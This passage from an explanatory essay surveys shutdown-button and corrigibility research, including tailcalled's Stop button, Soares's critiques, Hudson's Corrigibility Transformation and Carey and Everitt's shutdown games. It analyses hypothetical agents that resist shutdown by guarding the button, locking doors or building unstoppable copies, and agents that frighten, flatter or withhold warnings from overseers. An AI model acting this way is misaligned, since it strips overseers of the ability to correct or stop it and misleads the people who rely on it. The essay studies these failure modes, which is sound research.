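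Holtman found another fault while trying to complete a proof. The payment subtracts what a pure U_S-maximizer would earn from that point on, which is normally the same as what the agent itself will earn. The agent can raise the payment by building a device that reads its internal workings and sabotages electric car production only if it finds a pure U_S-maximizer there. The device never harms the real agent, but it lowers the amount subtracted. The simulated agent built one and then lobbied for an earlier press, as one would expect from Arbital's rule against negative utility functions. Holtman fixed the fault by giving the imagined U_S-maximizer the same internal workings as the real agent, so that the device has no difference to detect.

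Holtman argues that with this repair and the maintenance penalty, the agent meets all five of the 2015 demands, as long as U_N gives it no separate reason to press or disable the button and nothing in the world is strong enough to corrupt its reward function. Holtman concedes that the demands cover less than one would like, since an agent can meet them all and still lobby for other reasons, as in the second factory.

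### Making refusal free

*Corrigibility Transformation* has the agent evaluate its plans in a similar way, but without waiting for a press. Its author, Rubi Hudson, first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. An agent that can do this has no reason to use resources to block updates, so its resistance is reduced to a single yes-or-no choice. The reward scheme described earlier then makes accepting the better choice, because it rewards the agent as if it had refused and adds a small bonus for accepting.

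Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent is heading for a target worth 10. On the way it crosses a tile that has a 0.4 probability of triggering a shutdown request. It can first take a detour to a button that disables the tile, but the detour lowers the value of the trip to 9. The bonus for accepting the request is 0.1.

| | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
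| Go straight, accept shutdown | 6 | **10.1** |
| Disable the tile first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours refusing to shut down. If the designers only banned refusal, the agent would disable the tile. After the transformation, it goes straight to the target and shuts down if the tile signals it to.

A far-sighted agent might still resist updates in order to keep collecting these rewards, so the transformation makes the agent care only about its immediate reward. The agent can still act intelligently because that reward includes a long-term forecast of how well the original goal would do. The agent receives the reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so it has no motive to tamper with its goal afterwards. *Corrigibility Transformation* proves that the resulting goal is corrigible and doesn't reduce performance, if the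 original goal doesn't value its own survival and the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. The paper warns that designers have to make blocking updates at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent, since it otherwise has no reason to avoid blocking them.

*Corrigibility Transformation* also compares two earlier approaches. Orseau and Armstrong's safely interruptible agents (2016) pursue the original goal until they receive a shutdown signal, but this works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent and the signals. The paper raises a similar objection to Holtman's compensating term.

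That is a little unfair to Holtman, whose first paper puts the agent's reward function inside the world for this reason. But the second paper's proof requires that the agent's input signals have no direct effect on anything else, which is hard to arrange in a physical machine.

The transformation shares several of the payment's drawbacks, because it also values plans as if the agent will carry on. It gives the agent no reason to prepare for a new goal unless the original goal already did. An agent that had bet against receiving a shutdown signal would have a reason to stop people from sending one. If people respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the agent's forecast includes the power cut, so the agent has a motive to keep them from wanting to update it.

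### Whether the problem is solved

MIRI's supplement presents the shutdown problem as unsolved and goes through a series of failed fixes, starting with a shutdown routine, which the AI deletes, and a combined utility function, which gives the AI a reason to cause or prevent a press. The last fix, described only as "some other clever idea", has the same flaw as the 2015 correction, which is that the AI terrifies its user into pressing the button whenever it suffers a setback.

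MIRI also ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". According to the supplement, this suggests that correctability conflicts with the nature of planning. An AI becomes good at reaching goals by finding ways around obstacles, and a human who wants to change its goal is an obstacle.

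The inventor of Alice and Bob replied to this passage, wondering why MIRI still called the problem open when Soares had taken part in the 2014 discussion. The inventor is right on the narrow point. Terrifying the user after a setback helps an agent that conditions on the button staying up, but it does nothing for Bob, because his reward already reflects the setback when the button is pressed.

But MIRI wants the AI to preserve the code behind the button and build the same button into any machine it creates, as well as leave the button alone. Bob wouldn't do that. If he hired a courier to run ahead to Tower Bridge, he would have no reason to give the courier a radio, because the device would make up for whatever the courier failed to do at St Paul's. MIRI also says it should have called this the preference-learning problem, since the press was only a stand-in for the many corrections that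 humans might want to make. Holtman's terminal accepts any number of corrections, but its agent still has a motive to influence the people who make them.

Other commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* questioned how much MIRI's failures prove. One objected that the 2015 paper considers only agents that maximize expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another thought that research advanced enough to support MIRI's confidence would have produced some twenty papers like *Corrigibility*, each weakening the assumptions in a different way, proving impossibility theorems and working out how to evade them. The supplement itself acknowledges that nobody has worked on the problem nearly as hard as physicists have worked on string theory.

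## The agent that intervenes on the human's wish to stop it

Taylor's agent and Hobson's both intervene on the button, so they plan as if people's actions had no effect on whether it goes down. *Stop button*, a 2021 LessWrong post by the user tailcalled, moves the intervention back to the humans' wish to press it. The agent plans as if an outside force decided whether people want to stop it, but as if that wish still affected the button through their actions as usual.

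The post responds to Yudkowsky, who had called corrigibility "anti-natural" for an agent that plans coherently. The author, tailcalled, didn't necessarily disagree, but thought counterfactuals might still offer a way to achieve it.

### Someone tries, or nobody does

For any quantity X, tailcalled defines X_s as the value X would have if some human were made to try to press the button, and X_f as its value if no human ever tried. The agent adds the shutdown utility from the first case to the normal utility from the second, and picks the plan with the highest total:

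*E[U_S | do(someone tries)] + E[U_N | do(nobody tries)]*

U_S is high if the button goes down and the AI shuts down within a minute or so, and low otherwise. To calculate the two terms, the agent needs a model of the world that contains a variable for "a human wants to press the button". It runs the model once for each value of that variable, resetting the variable to that value at every step, whatever the rest of the model implies.

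Suppose a proper shutdown and normal operation are each worth 10:

| Plan | Someone tries (U_S) | Nobody tries (U_N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button working | 10 | 10 | **20** |
| Guard the button | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Spend 1 on talking people out of pressing | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Guarding the shutdown button fails as a strategy for the agent, because someone still tries to press the button and can't. The agent also wastes effort if it tries to persuade people, because the intervention has already fixed whether they want to stop it.

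Intervening on the human's wish improves on setting the button directly. In the 2014 discussion of Soares's formula, a commenter imagined an agent that takes apart the machine people use to press its button, and loses nothing by doing so. An agent that intervenes on the wish would lose 10, because an attempt to stop it counts only if it leads to a shutdown. The AI in Hobson's *Stop buttons and causal graphs* ignores a hand moving towards its button, but this agent treats the hand as a reason to shut down. If the button is reliable, neither of the cases the agent considers contains a person pressing it without effect, so the agent has no reason to prepare for people who resist after a failed press. It also turns down the stranger's bet that humans and button will disagree.

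According to the post, the agent behaves as if it were permanently 50% unsure whether it should stop or continue, and as if people's wishes could tell it which. A commenter objected that when the agent calculates the U_N term, it will keep assuming that nobody is pressing the button even after somebody has. The author answered that the agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each thing it might observe, instead of evaluating its actions one at a time, and the same policy has to be used in both cases. The best policy is to shut down if people try to press the button and otherwise continue with the job.

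The commenter then pointed out that the agent may be unsure what it has seen. Suppose normal operation is worth 10,000, a shutdown is still worth 10, and the agent is 99% sure that it is seeing a real attempt to shut it down rather than, for example, a faked camera image. It expects 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 from carrying on and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 from shutting down, so it carries on. It also has a reason to disable anything that might stop it before it is sure. The author agreed that designers would have to balance the two utilities against how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the value they give to shutdown matters again.

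### What the goal leaves out

*Stop button* itself lists several problems with this agent. A person who wants to stop the AI might trip and die on the way to the button, so an agent that maximizes U_S would watch people closely and press the button for them as soon as it was sure of their wish. Dead people can't try to press the button, so the agent also has a reason to keep people alive, possibly in conditions worse than death. And if "someone" means anyone, a single objector anywhere is enough to stop the AI. Designers could count only the people nearby, but then it is unclear what should happen when nobody is nearby.

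The agent also takes people's wishes at face value. In one of the post's scenarios, hostile aliens want to stop a friendly AI that is protecting humanity. The AI keeps them away from the button, but watches for any human who wants to press it. The aliens work this out and alter people's brains to make them want the AI to stop, and the AI presses the button on those people's behalf. The design removes the agent's reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't help with manipulation by anyone else.

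A more serious gap is that U_S covers only the agent itself. In the post's example, an AI starts turning the world into paperclips and stops when people press its button, but its drones carry on and kill everyone. Both terms of the goal are still high. Soares argued in the comments that the agent has a positive reason to build an unconnected copy of itself, because the copy can pursue U_N whatever happens to the original. The author thought this reason was weak, since under do(nobody tries) the button could be pressed only by accident. But the author later noticed that the agent could also arrange to be switched on again after a shutdown, which would satisfy U_S and leave it free to pursue U_N.

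The post suggests subtracting a penalty for the agent's impact on the world, calculated as if the button were pressed, but doesn't develop the idea.

### The humans' alarm on Tuesday

Soares tested the proposal with a story. On Monday, the agent gets bad news about how much U_N it can achieve, and considers frightening people into pressing the button to get U_S instead. It decides against this because a wish it caused itself doesn't count. On Tuesday, it sets up a machine for killing everyone, because U_N favours that. The humans are horrified and want to shut it down. The agent locks the doors and shields the button, explaining that they want to press it "for causes", whereas it cares only about wishes that come from an outside intervention.

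He couldn't see how the humans' alarm would be a reason to shut down on Tuesday without also being worth producing on Monday.

The author's best answer is that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. On Tuesday people are already trying to reach the button, so do(someone tries) matches the facts, and a plan that locks the doors earns no U_S. On Monday nobody is trying, so do(someone tries) describes a hypothetical case, but the agent still earns U_S by being ready to let people stop it if they try.

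The intervention changes only the human's wish to stop the agent, so the killing machine is still visible under do(someone tries). An attempt in the altered model can therefore look exactly like a real one. If it does, the agent can't lock the doors only when an attempt has ordinary causes, because a policy of resisting the real attempt would also resist the imagined one. I think Tuesday's scenario fails as an objection to the goal if the agent chooses a whole policy and the attempts it considers are realistic enough.

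### Frightening people to find out

Soares asked for a description of what the agent believes and wants, separate from how anyone would train it. In one version he tried, a hidden coin decides each morning whether people will try to stop the agent that day. An outside force steps in only if people don't act as the coin decided. The agent pursues U_S if the coin calls for a shutdown and U_N if it doesn't, so it wants to know how the coin landed.

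The agent's quickest way to find out whether people will press the shutdown button is to frighten them as soon as it starts running. If they press the button, the agent shuts down. If they are terrified and still don't press it, something must be preventing them, and the agent can pursue U_N without any precautions. Soares argued that this would work better than using resources to prepare for both possibilities.

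To put made-up numbers on this, let normal operation be worth 10 if the agent goes all out from the start, but only 8 if it stays ready for a shutdown while it waits. Shutting down is worth 10, and frightening people costs 0.5 in either case. The agent gives each case a weight of one half:

| | The coin fixes only whether people try | The coin also fixes when they try |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, and stay ready for both | 9 | **9** |
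| Frighten people first | **9.5** | 8.5 |

In the left-hand column, frightening people gets the agent the answer earlier. This spares it a loss of 2 in half of the cases, so it is worth doing if the agent loses less than 1 by doing it. In the right-hand column, frightened people behave just as calm ones would, so the agent loses 0.5, learns nothing and still has to stay ready.

The author replied that the intervention applies throughout, not only once people depart from the coin's result. Soares answered that this alone wouldn't stop the agent from learning something by scaring people. Both points are right, because the answer depends on whether the intervention also fixes the timing. The author agreed that the agent would want to know which case it was in, but insisted that nothing the agent can change should affect people's behaviour in training.

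Later in the thread, the author added that frightened people might hide their wish to stop the AI, and that the AI would learn more by making the button easy to reach. But the author acknowledged that other kinds of pressure might work, such as pretending the button will soon be out of reach.

### People who change their minds

Fixing the timing is hard because people can want to stop the agent one day and not the next. *Stop button* suggested running a simulation with one model of people for a while, then swapping in another. Soares took this to mean that an initial coin flip determines what people want at first, and a later flip takes over at some unknown time and determines which utility counts.

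Suppose the wait for the later coin has a half-life of one year. If people try to press the button on the third day, there is only about a 0.6% chance that the later coin caused the attempt, so the attempt raises the agent's probability that it should shut down from 50% to about 50.3%. The agent has good reason to guard the button until it knows more. After twenty years, the later coin has almost certainly landed, and an attempt is strong evidence that the agent should shut down.

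The author replied that do(someone tries) should cover every sequence of wishes in which somebody tries at some point, while do(nobody tries) should mean that nobody ever does. A single attempt is then enough to show which case holds. Soares answered that the agent could still benefit from frightening people, an objection the author had given up trying to predict when asked. If a series of coins controls whether people are free to want a shutdown, an agent that picks somebody up and scares them will find out sooner how the coins landed.

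Soares then proposed a better version. The strength of people's wish to stop the agent varies randomly over time, and the agent assumes that its actions never affect this strength. The agent pursues U_S if the wish ever passes a certain threshold and U_N otherwise. It therefore doesn't expect scaring people to make the wish pass the threshold any sooner. Soares wrote that he couldn't break this version in 30 seconds, "which is progress".

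The author objected that if the course came from an endless series of coin tosses, people would almost certainly want to press the button eventually, so the agent might as well press it at once. Designers could avoid this by giving half the weight to courses that never reach the threshold. But then the longer people left the agent alone, the more confident it would grow that they always would. If the first attempt also had a half-life of one year, then after ten years without an attempt, the probability that one would ever come would fall to about 0.1%. If a shutdown were worth 10, the agent would then dismantle its button for a gain of little more than 0.01.

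Another commenter predicted something similar, and the author agreed it would happen if the simulated runs were long enough to cover the agent's plans. The agent could instead choose each action separately, so that it always prepares both for somebody trying to stop it and for nobody trying. But it would then give full weight to the case where nobody tries, even while somebody was pressing the button, which is the problem that choosing a whole policy had solved.

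### Betting on being left alone

Soares pointed out that anyone could "steal this AI's lunch money" by betting on whether people will want to shut it down as soon as it acts in a frightening way. In his example, someone offers the AI $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down.

Suppose the AI has to stake $1 million, and people would actually stop it 99 times out of 100. It would lose $989,000 on average, but it still accepts the bet, because it is certain to win under do(nobody tries) and U_S gives no weight to money under do(someone tries). This agent correctly judges bets on whether the button will respond to the humans, which Taylor's agent misjudges. But it misjudges bets on how the humans will respond to its conduct, because its intervention cuts the link between its conduct and their response.

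The new mistake is arguably more dangerous, because the other party takes the agent's money and also gets it to do the unsafe thing. The agent has the same blind spot even when there is no bet. As the post acknowledges, the threat of shutdown never gives the agent a reason to behave well, so any wish to please people has to come from U_N.

Soares thought the proposal contained a worthwhile observation all the same. An agent that assumes it can't affect people's wish to stop it sees no reason to hide from them that its purposes conflict with theirs. (It may still have other reasons to hide this, as the post notes, if U_N rewards being trusted.)

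After talking to a colleague at MIRI, Soares compared tailcalled's proposal with one they already knew. In MIRI's version, a hidden variable outside physics determines whether the agent should shut down. Once the button is pressed, the agent acts as if this variable were true, without treating the press as evidence about it. In tailcalled's version, the agent does treat the press as evidence, and denies only that its own actions can influence the press. This gives it a reason to keep the button around, but Soares considered its beliefs more false and more brittle.

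### An agent that has never met people who react

His remaining objection concerns what happens after training. He would train the agent by deep learning in a simulator that connects a model of the physical world to a model of people only through their bodies. The designers would swap in simulated people who want to press the button or who don't, and adjust the agent towards U_S or U_N accordingly. The simulated attempts to stop the agent would have to cover the ways real people behave, or the agent might let itself be stopped only by someone who acted in one peculiar way.

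In all of these simulations, people's wish to stop the agent is independent of what it does, whereas real people respond to its behavior. Soares imagined the agent noticing that nothing is controlling their wishes, concluding that it has left training, and finding that its utility function doesn't cover this situation. It might then prevent a shutdown while it waited for the interventions to resume, or pursue other goals it had acquired.

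This objection applies to the training, not the goal. An agent that calculates the two do(...) terms for itself can know that people react to it, but it leaves their reactions out when it plans, so its goal applies to people who react just as it does to anyone else. The trained agent has no such formula, only whatever habits scored well among people who never reacted, and nothing guarantees how those habits will carry over to people who do.

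The author argued that training can't produce an agent that scares people to test them, because nothing in training rewards it. Soares replied that evolution never rewarded the invention of condoms either. People invented them by combining abilities and desires that evolution had favoured for other reasons. An agent that has learned to investigate its surroundings to make more paperclips may also investigate the people near its shutdown button.

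The author suggested that a neural network could learn an exception for this one topic, a sort of "blocker" on its general understanding of people. Soares thought a sufficiently intelligent agent would instead notice that physics explains everything except these people's wishes, and would try to find out why. He was wary of any scheme that depends on the AI not figuring out what is going on.

The author at first doubted that reality would be unfamiliar to the agent if the training simulations gave events like the real ones a fair probability, but later conceded that this doubt was mistaken. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, thirty heads in a row is the most likely single sequence of thirty tosses. Yet a method for estimating the coin's bias can work well on nearly every other sequence and fail badly on that one.

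The author still thought the stop button was safe from this problem, because the agent shuts down soon after people turn against it and so sees very little evidence that they react. But this reasoning only covers what the agent learns from attempts on its own button. An agent that already knows enough about people from other sources may not need to wait for such an attempt.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up from December 2021, accepts that the objection is strong for anything more complicated than a button. Its example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designers secretly pick a dish, have people ask for it at random times and for random reasons, and reward the AI if the people get it. The AI learns to treat what people say as evidence about the secret dish. At a real meetup, people object to a dish just after the AI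 suggests it. This might be a coincidence the first time, but after several times the AI can infer that they are reacting to its suggestions. Their objections are then no evidence about a secret dish, so the AI has no reason to respect them.

More training of the same kind wouldn't help much. If an objection happens to follow a suggestion in 1 out of 20 training cases, the probability of five in a row is about 3 in 10 million. An AI that started to ignore people after the fifth would lose almost nothing in training, but would ignore them at nearly every real meetup.

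The follow-up considers judging the AI by its worst case, but predicts that the worst cases would be extreme and unhelpful. Making the simulated people more realistic would mean letting the AI influence when they object, which would again give it a motive to manipulate them. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* ends with a tentative solution in which the simulated people react to the AI's policy, but the AI must choose a policy that is best when it holds those reactions fixed. This closely resembles Taylor and Olah's search for a stable plan. The author worried that such a search might oscillate endlessly, as the simpler form of their rule does in the asteroid example.

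## What can be proved about causal indifference: Carey and Everitt's shutdown games

Critics have mostly attacked these designs with counterexamples, each showing one case that the agent handles badly. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt instead work out which conditions would guarantee that a shutdown button protects the person using it, then check which of those conditions each design meets. Causal indifference does better than utility indifference. But the proof assumes that the agent's behaviour leaves people able to tell when they should press the button, and the design gives the agent no reason to behave that way.

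### A game with two decisions

Carey and Everitt use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark some variables as an agent's decisions and others as utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. Once the agent has picked a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, and do(...) has its usual meaning.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford thesis that reprints the paper, uses the name "shutdown game" for any such diagram with two decisions by one agent and this chain in it:

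*first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility*

The shutdown request corresponds to the button press in the 2015 model. The diagram may contain other variables and arrows, and its last variable, U, represents what the human really cares about, whereas the 2015 model had only the agent's two utility functions, U_N and U_S. The shutdown game also separates deciding to obey from shutting down. An agent may decide to obey but fail to shut down, because a shutdown counts only if everything the agent has built stops too. A utility of zero represents a neutral outcome, and a policy is "beneficial" if the human's expected utility is at least zero.

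The running example in *Human Control* is a chatbot whose user enjoys talking to it with probability 0.5. U is 0 if the chatbot shuts down. If it keeps running, U is 1 when the user enjoys talking to it and −1 when they don't. Users ask for a shutdown exactly when they aren't enjoying the conversation, unless the chatbot manipulates them into asking for the opposite of what they want.

| Policy | User enjoys it | User doesn't | Average U |
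|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | runs: 1 | shuts down: 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, obey | shuts down: 0 | runs: −1 | −0.5 |
| Don't manipulate, do the opposite | shuts down: 0 | runs: −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | runs: 1 | shuts down: 0 | 0.5 |

The chatbot in the second row obeys every request but still leaves users worse off than if it had never run. The chatbot in the last row gives users what they want, but they cannot control it.

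### Vigilance, obedience and caution

The safety guarantee rests on three properties.

- **Vigilance.** The human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they should expect a lower U from letting the agent carry on than from shutting it down. They may also ask when they don't need to.
- **Obedience.** The probability of a shutdown under do(request) is 1. The intervention matters here, because an agent that stops people from ever asking has disobeyed no actual request.
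- **Caution.** If the agent were shut down, the expected U would be at least zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy with all three properties is beneficial. To see why, suppose a light in a control room tells the human how things are going:

| Light | Probability | U if the agent carries on | U if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Amber | 0.3 | −5 | −1 |
| Red | 0.1 | −100 | −6 |

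Shutting down every time would be worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3 on average, so the agent is cautious. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown on amber and red, and an obedient agent complies, so in those rows the human gets the shutdown value. On green, the human either asks and gets 2 or doesn't ask and gets 10. The light comes on before the agent's second decision, so a shutdown can't change how often each colour appears. Since no row gives less than its shutdown value, the average is at least 0.3. It is 5.1 if the human lets the agent run on green.

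The guarantee fails if any one of the properties is missing. If the human overlooks the red light, or the agent ignores the request that follows it, the average drops to −4.3. Caution rules out a less obvious failure, in which the agent makes itself so indispensable that switching it off would be worth −200 whatever the light shows. A vigilant human would then never request shutdown, and the average would be −5.5 even though the agent would have obeyed. Bad bets like those of Taylor's agent can also violate caution, since a shutdown doesn't bring back money the agent has already staked.

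The guarantee only sets a lower bound on U. A human who always asks for a shutdown counts as vigilant but gets nothing useful from the agent. The guarantee also permits some manipulation, as long as the agent compensates for it. In the paper's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might well let that agent continue.

### What causal indifference secures

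The formal definition has the agent choose the policy with the highest value of:

*E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)]*

This has the same form as Taylor's rule with equal weights. In the proof, U_S is −k if the agent fails to shut down and 0 if it shuts down. Carey and Everitt show that some value of k gives a policy with all three properties if at least one obedient policy exists and if, for every large enough k, the highest-scoring policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant.

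So the theorem derives obedience and assumes the rest. The derivation is a matter of making disobedience expensive. Suppose U_N can be anything from 0 to 10, and some policy has a 1% chance of failing to shut down when asked. Its expected penalty is 0.01 × k, so if k is above 1,000, it scores below any obedient policy. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of failing would need a k of more than 10 million. The diagram allows only finitely many policies, so some k is large enough for all of them, but designers wouldn't know which. (The published proof sets k from the best U_N available, which can be too low if obedience is very costly. Using the gap between the best and worst U_N repairs it.)

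Utility indifference needs stronger assumptions because a utility-indifferent agent picks its first action as if no shutdown request were coming, as it did with the machinery that nobody could stop. It may therefore build a copy of itself that no second decision can stop. The causally indifferent agent chooses both decisions together, and one of the two terms in its objective always contains a request, so the penalty of k counts against building the copy.

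This difference shows up in the theorems. For causal indifference, it is enough that at least one first action leaves the agent a way to obey. For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt have to assume that every first action that is best for U_N does so. They also have to assume that shutting down is harmless under every policy, and that every instruction has some chance of being given. Even then, they prove only that the agent obeys the requests that actually occur.

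### Agents that try to work out what the human wants

A rival approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the agent maximizes the human's utility, U, without knowing exactly what it is, and treats the human's actions as evidence about it. Such an agent has a reason to shut down when it learns that the human would be better off if it did, and *Human Control* proves a theorem to this effect. The theorem assumes that the agent learns the human's preferences exactly, knows everything relevant that the human has seen, and can bring about a shutdown. It also assumes that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

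A CIRL agent does not value obedience for its own sake. The chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask scores 0.5, the same as the honest one, so a CIRL agent has no reason to prefer honesty. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would score −1, while shutting down would score 0.

The approach also depends on the agent's model of people. In another of the paper's examples, a human wants one of three things with equal probability: a shutdown, task 1 or task 2. The agent can scramble the human's report, for a small bonus, and then decode it. Let the right task be worth 1, the wrong one −1 and the bonus 0.1 whenever the agent runs. An honest, obedient agent averages 0.67. One that scrambles the report and decodes it correctly averages 0.73, so a CIRL agent that is sure of its decoding will do that. If manipulation scrambles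 reports differently from how the agent believes, it averages −0.6. (The payoff formula printed in the paper has a bonus of 1, which would raise this to 0, but the text gives −2/3.)

Carey and Everitt use a test of control called non-obstruction. An agent passes it for a given change in the human's values if the human would still do at least as well as under a shutdown. They prove that an agent passes for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Designers therefore have a reason to want obedience even from an agent that already seems to know what people want. Causal indifference makes an agent obedient but does not ensure vigilance.

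### Flattery as a side effect

*Human Control* includes a case in which a causally indifferent agent manipulates its overseer without caring whether this changes the request. In the chatbot example, suppose running is now worth 1 to users who enjoy it and −3 to those who don't. A flattering style adds 0.1 to U_N. It also leads half of the users who would be better off stopping to believe that all is well, so they don't ask for a shutdown.

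| | Plain style | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| U_N under do(no request) | 1 | 1.1 |
| U_S under do(request) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's total | 1 | **1.1** |
| Human's real average U | **0.5** | −0.25 |

The agent flatters its users. It still obeys every request, and shutting it down is harmless, so it is obedient and cautious. But a quarter of all users are now losing 3 and not asking it to stop, and on average people would be better off without the chatbot. A utility-indifferent agent makes the same choice. (The formulas printed with this example, which the thesis repeats, don't fit its description. Swapping "and" with "or" in one and 3 with 4 in the other gives the −1/4 stated in the text.)

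Taylor's agent manipulated people because it was planning for their resistance after a failed press. This agent gains nothing from influencing its users' requests. It would flatter them if that raised its score by 0.001 and stop if that lowered its score by 0.001, so whether people keep control depends on which style scores better. It will also omit an honest warning if writing one lowers U_N by 0.1, because both interventions fix the request, so the warning can't affect it.

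Keeping people uninformed is less dangerous than misleading them, at least if they stay vigilant. Suppose users couldn't tell at all whether the chatbot was good for them. Letting it run would be worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, so a vigilant user would always ask for a shutdown and get 0, making the chatbot useless but harmless.

### No incentive to control the request

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an "instrumental control incentive", which makes precise what causal indifference removes. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if it could gain or lose utility through its influence on X alone. More precisely, the incentive exists when, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X responded as though the agent had made some other decision while the actual decision's other effects stayed the same.

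Suppose first that a chatbot obeys requests and earns 1 for staying on, plus the 0.1 for flattery. When it flatters users, 75% let it run, so its expected reward is 0.85. If users made their requests as though it had used the plain style, only 50% would let it run, and its expected reward would be 0.6. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the request. The causally indifferent chatbot still flatters users, but it has no such incentive, because its goal fixes the request by intervention and its expected reward is 1.1 in both cases.

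Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. Designers can therefore rule out the incentive by inspecting the diagram, without knowing any probabilities. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts change a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. Rewarding the system for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions removes the path through the changed opinions, although the posts may still change the user's opinions.

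The definition deliberately leaves out such side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that intention requires the same kind of path, running from the agent's decision through the intended outcome to its utility. By that standard, the flattering chatbot doesn't intend to keep users from asking for a shutdown. Carey adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence is useful to the agent. Vigilance depends on this broader kind of influence, because misleading a user has the same effect on them whether or not the agent gains from it.

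### Who keeps the human vigilant

Carey and Everitt propose their own algorithm, which maximizes any reward subject to the constraints that the agent is obedient and cautious and that the human is vigilant. If some policy meets these constraints, the algorithm is safe by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function, and designers who could specify U could have the agent maximize it directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, or penalties for large or hard-to-reverse effects.

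Carey writes in the thesis that we still need a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to supply part of this incentive by scoring the agent separately on five things: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that task performance can never outweigh the safety scores. Nayebi criticizes earlier causal work for assuming access to the human's utility, but the proof that this agent benefits people reuses Carey and Everitt's guarantee and still assumes a vigilant human.

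The truthfulness score wouldn't necessarily produce a warning. It gives full marks if everything the agent says is true, so an agent that keeps quiet about a danger scores as well as one that gives an honest warning. Nayebi also extends the results to many rounds and to agents that create other agents, with a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour when the scores are slightly wrong. The accompanying guarantee of benefit is much weaker, because it holds only if even the worst round is worth as much, on average, as any single round can be.

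An agent can sometimes best preserve vigilance by getting itself shut down. For this reason, Thorstad drops the usual ban on causing shutdown requests and requires only that the agent not try to prevent them in the relevant circumstances. An agent about to cause a catastrophe is then allowed to urge people to stop it. Carey and Everitt's three properties also allow this, but causal indifference gives the agent no reason to do it, because the agent's goal gives no weight to whether it prompted or prevented a request.

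## A proof that indifference and accurate betting conflict

Taylor's agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses its button, but it makes terrible bets about whether someone will. Bob, whose device compensates him when Alice presses, can bet sensibly on what she will do, but the bet gives him a reason to influence her. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which the LessWrong user Audere posted in May 2023, proves that no agent can avoid both faults in every situation unless its preferences are circular.

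### The two conditions

In the proof, designers want an agent to pursue a utility function U and to be indifferent to a certain event. For a shutdown button, the event is the button press and U is U_N.

- **Sane pure bets.** If two acts make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one act has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that act.

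The sane pure bets condition is part of the 2015 paper's fifth demand, that the agent otherwise maximize U_N. The weak indifference condition expresses the second and third demands, that the agent have no incentive to prevent or cause a button press. Suppose an agent prefers act B even though act A does better both with a press and without one. B's only possible advantage is that it changes the probability of a press, so the agent gives up utility to make that change.

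Under a more obvious definition of indifference, the agent doesn't care which of two acts it performs if they do equally well given a press and equally well given no press. Audere shows that this condition and sane pure bets together imply weak indifference. Suppose act A does better than act B in both cases, and a third act, C, has A's payoffs and B's probability of a press. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers C to B. It is indifferent between A and C under the more obvious definition, so it also prefers A to B. The agent doesn't have to be able to perform C, but it must have preferences about it, so this step assumes that the agent can compare any combination of payoffs and probabilities.

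### Betting on a war

Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. To place a bet, it pays a courier to take a letter to somebody in one of the countries. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent opponent of war and will try to persuade the king of the country he visits to surrender, so it will probably lose.

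| Act | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions settle four comparisons:

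1. The agent prefers NS to NN. The courier goes to Northland either way, so the probabilities are the same, and NS has the higher expected utility (sane pure bets).
2. It prefers SS to NS, because SS is worth 0.1 more whoever wins (weak indifference).
3. It prefers SN to SS. The courier goes to Southland either way, and SN has the higher expected utility (sane pure bets).
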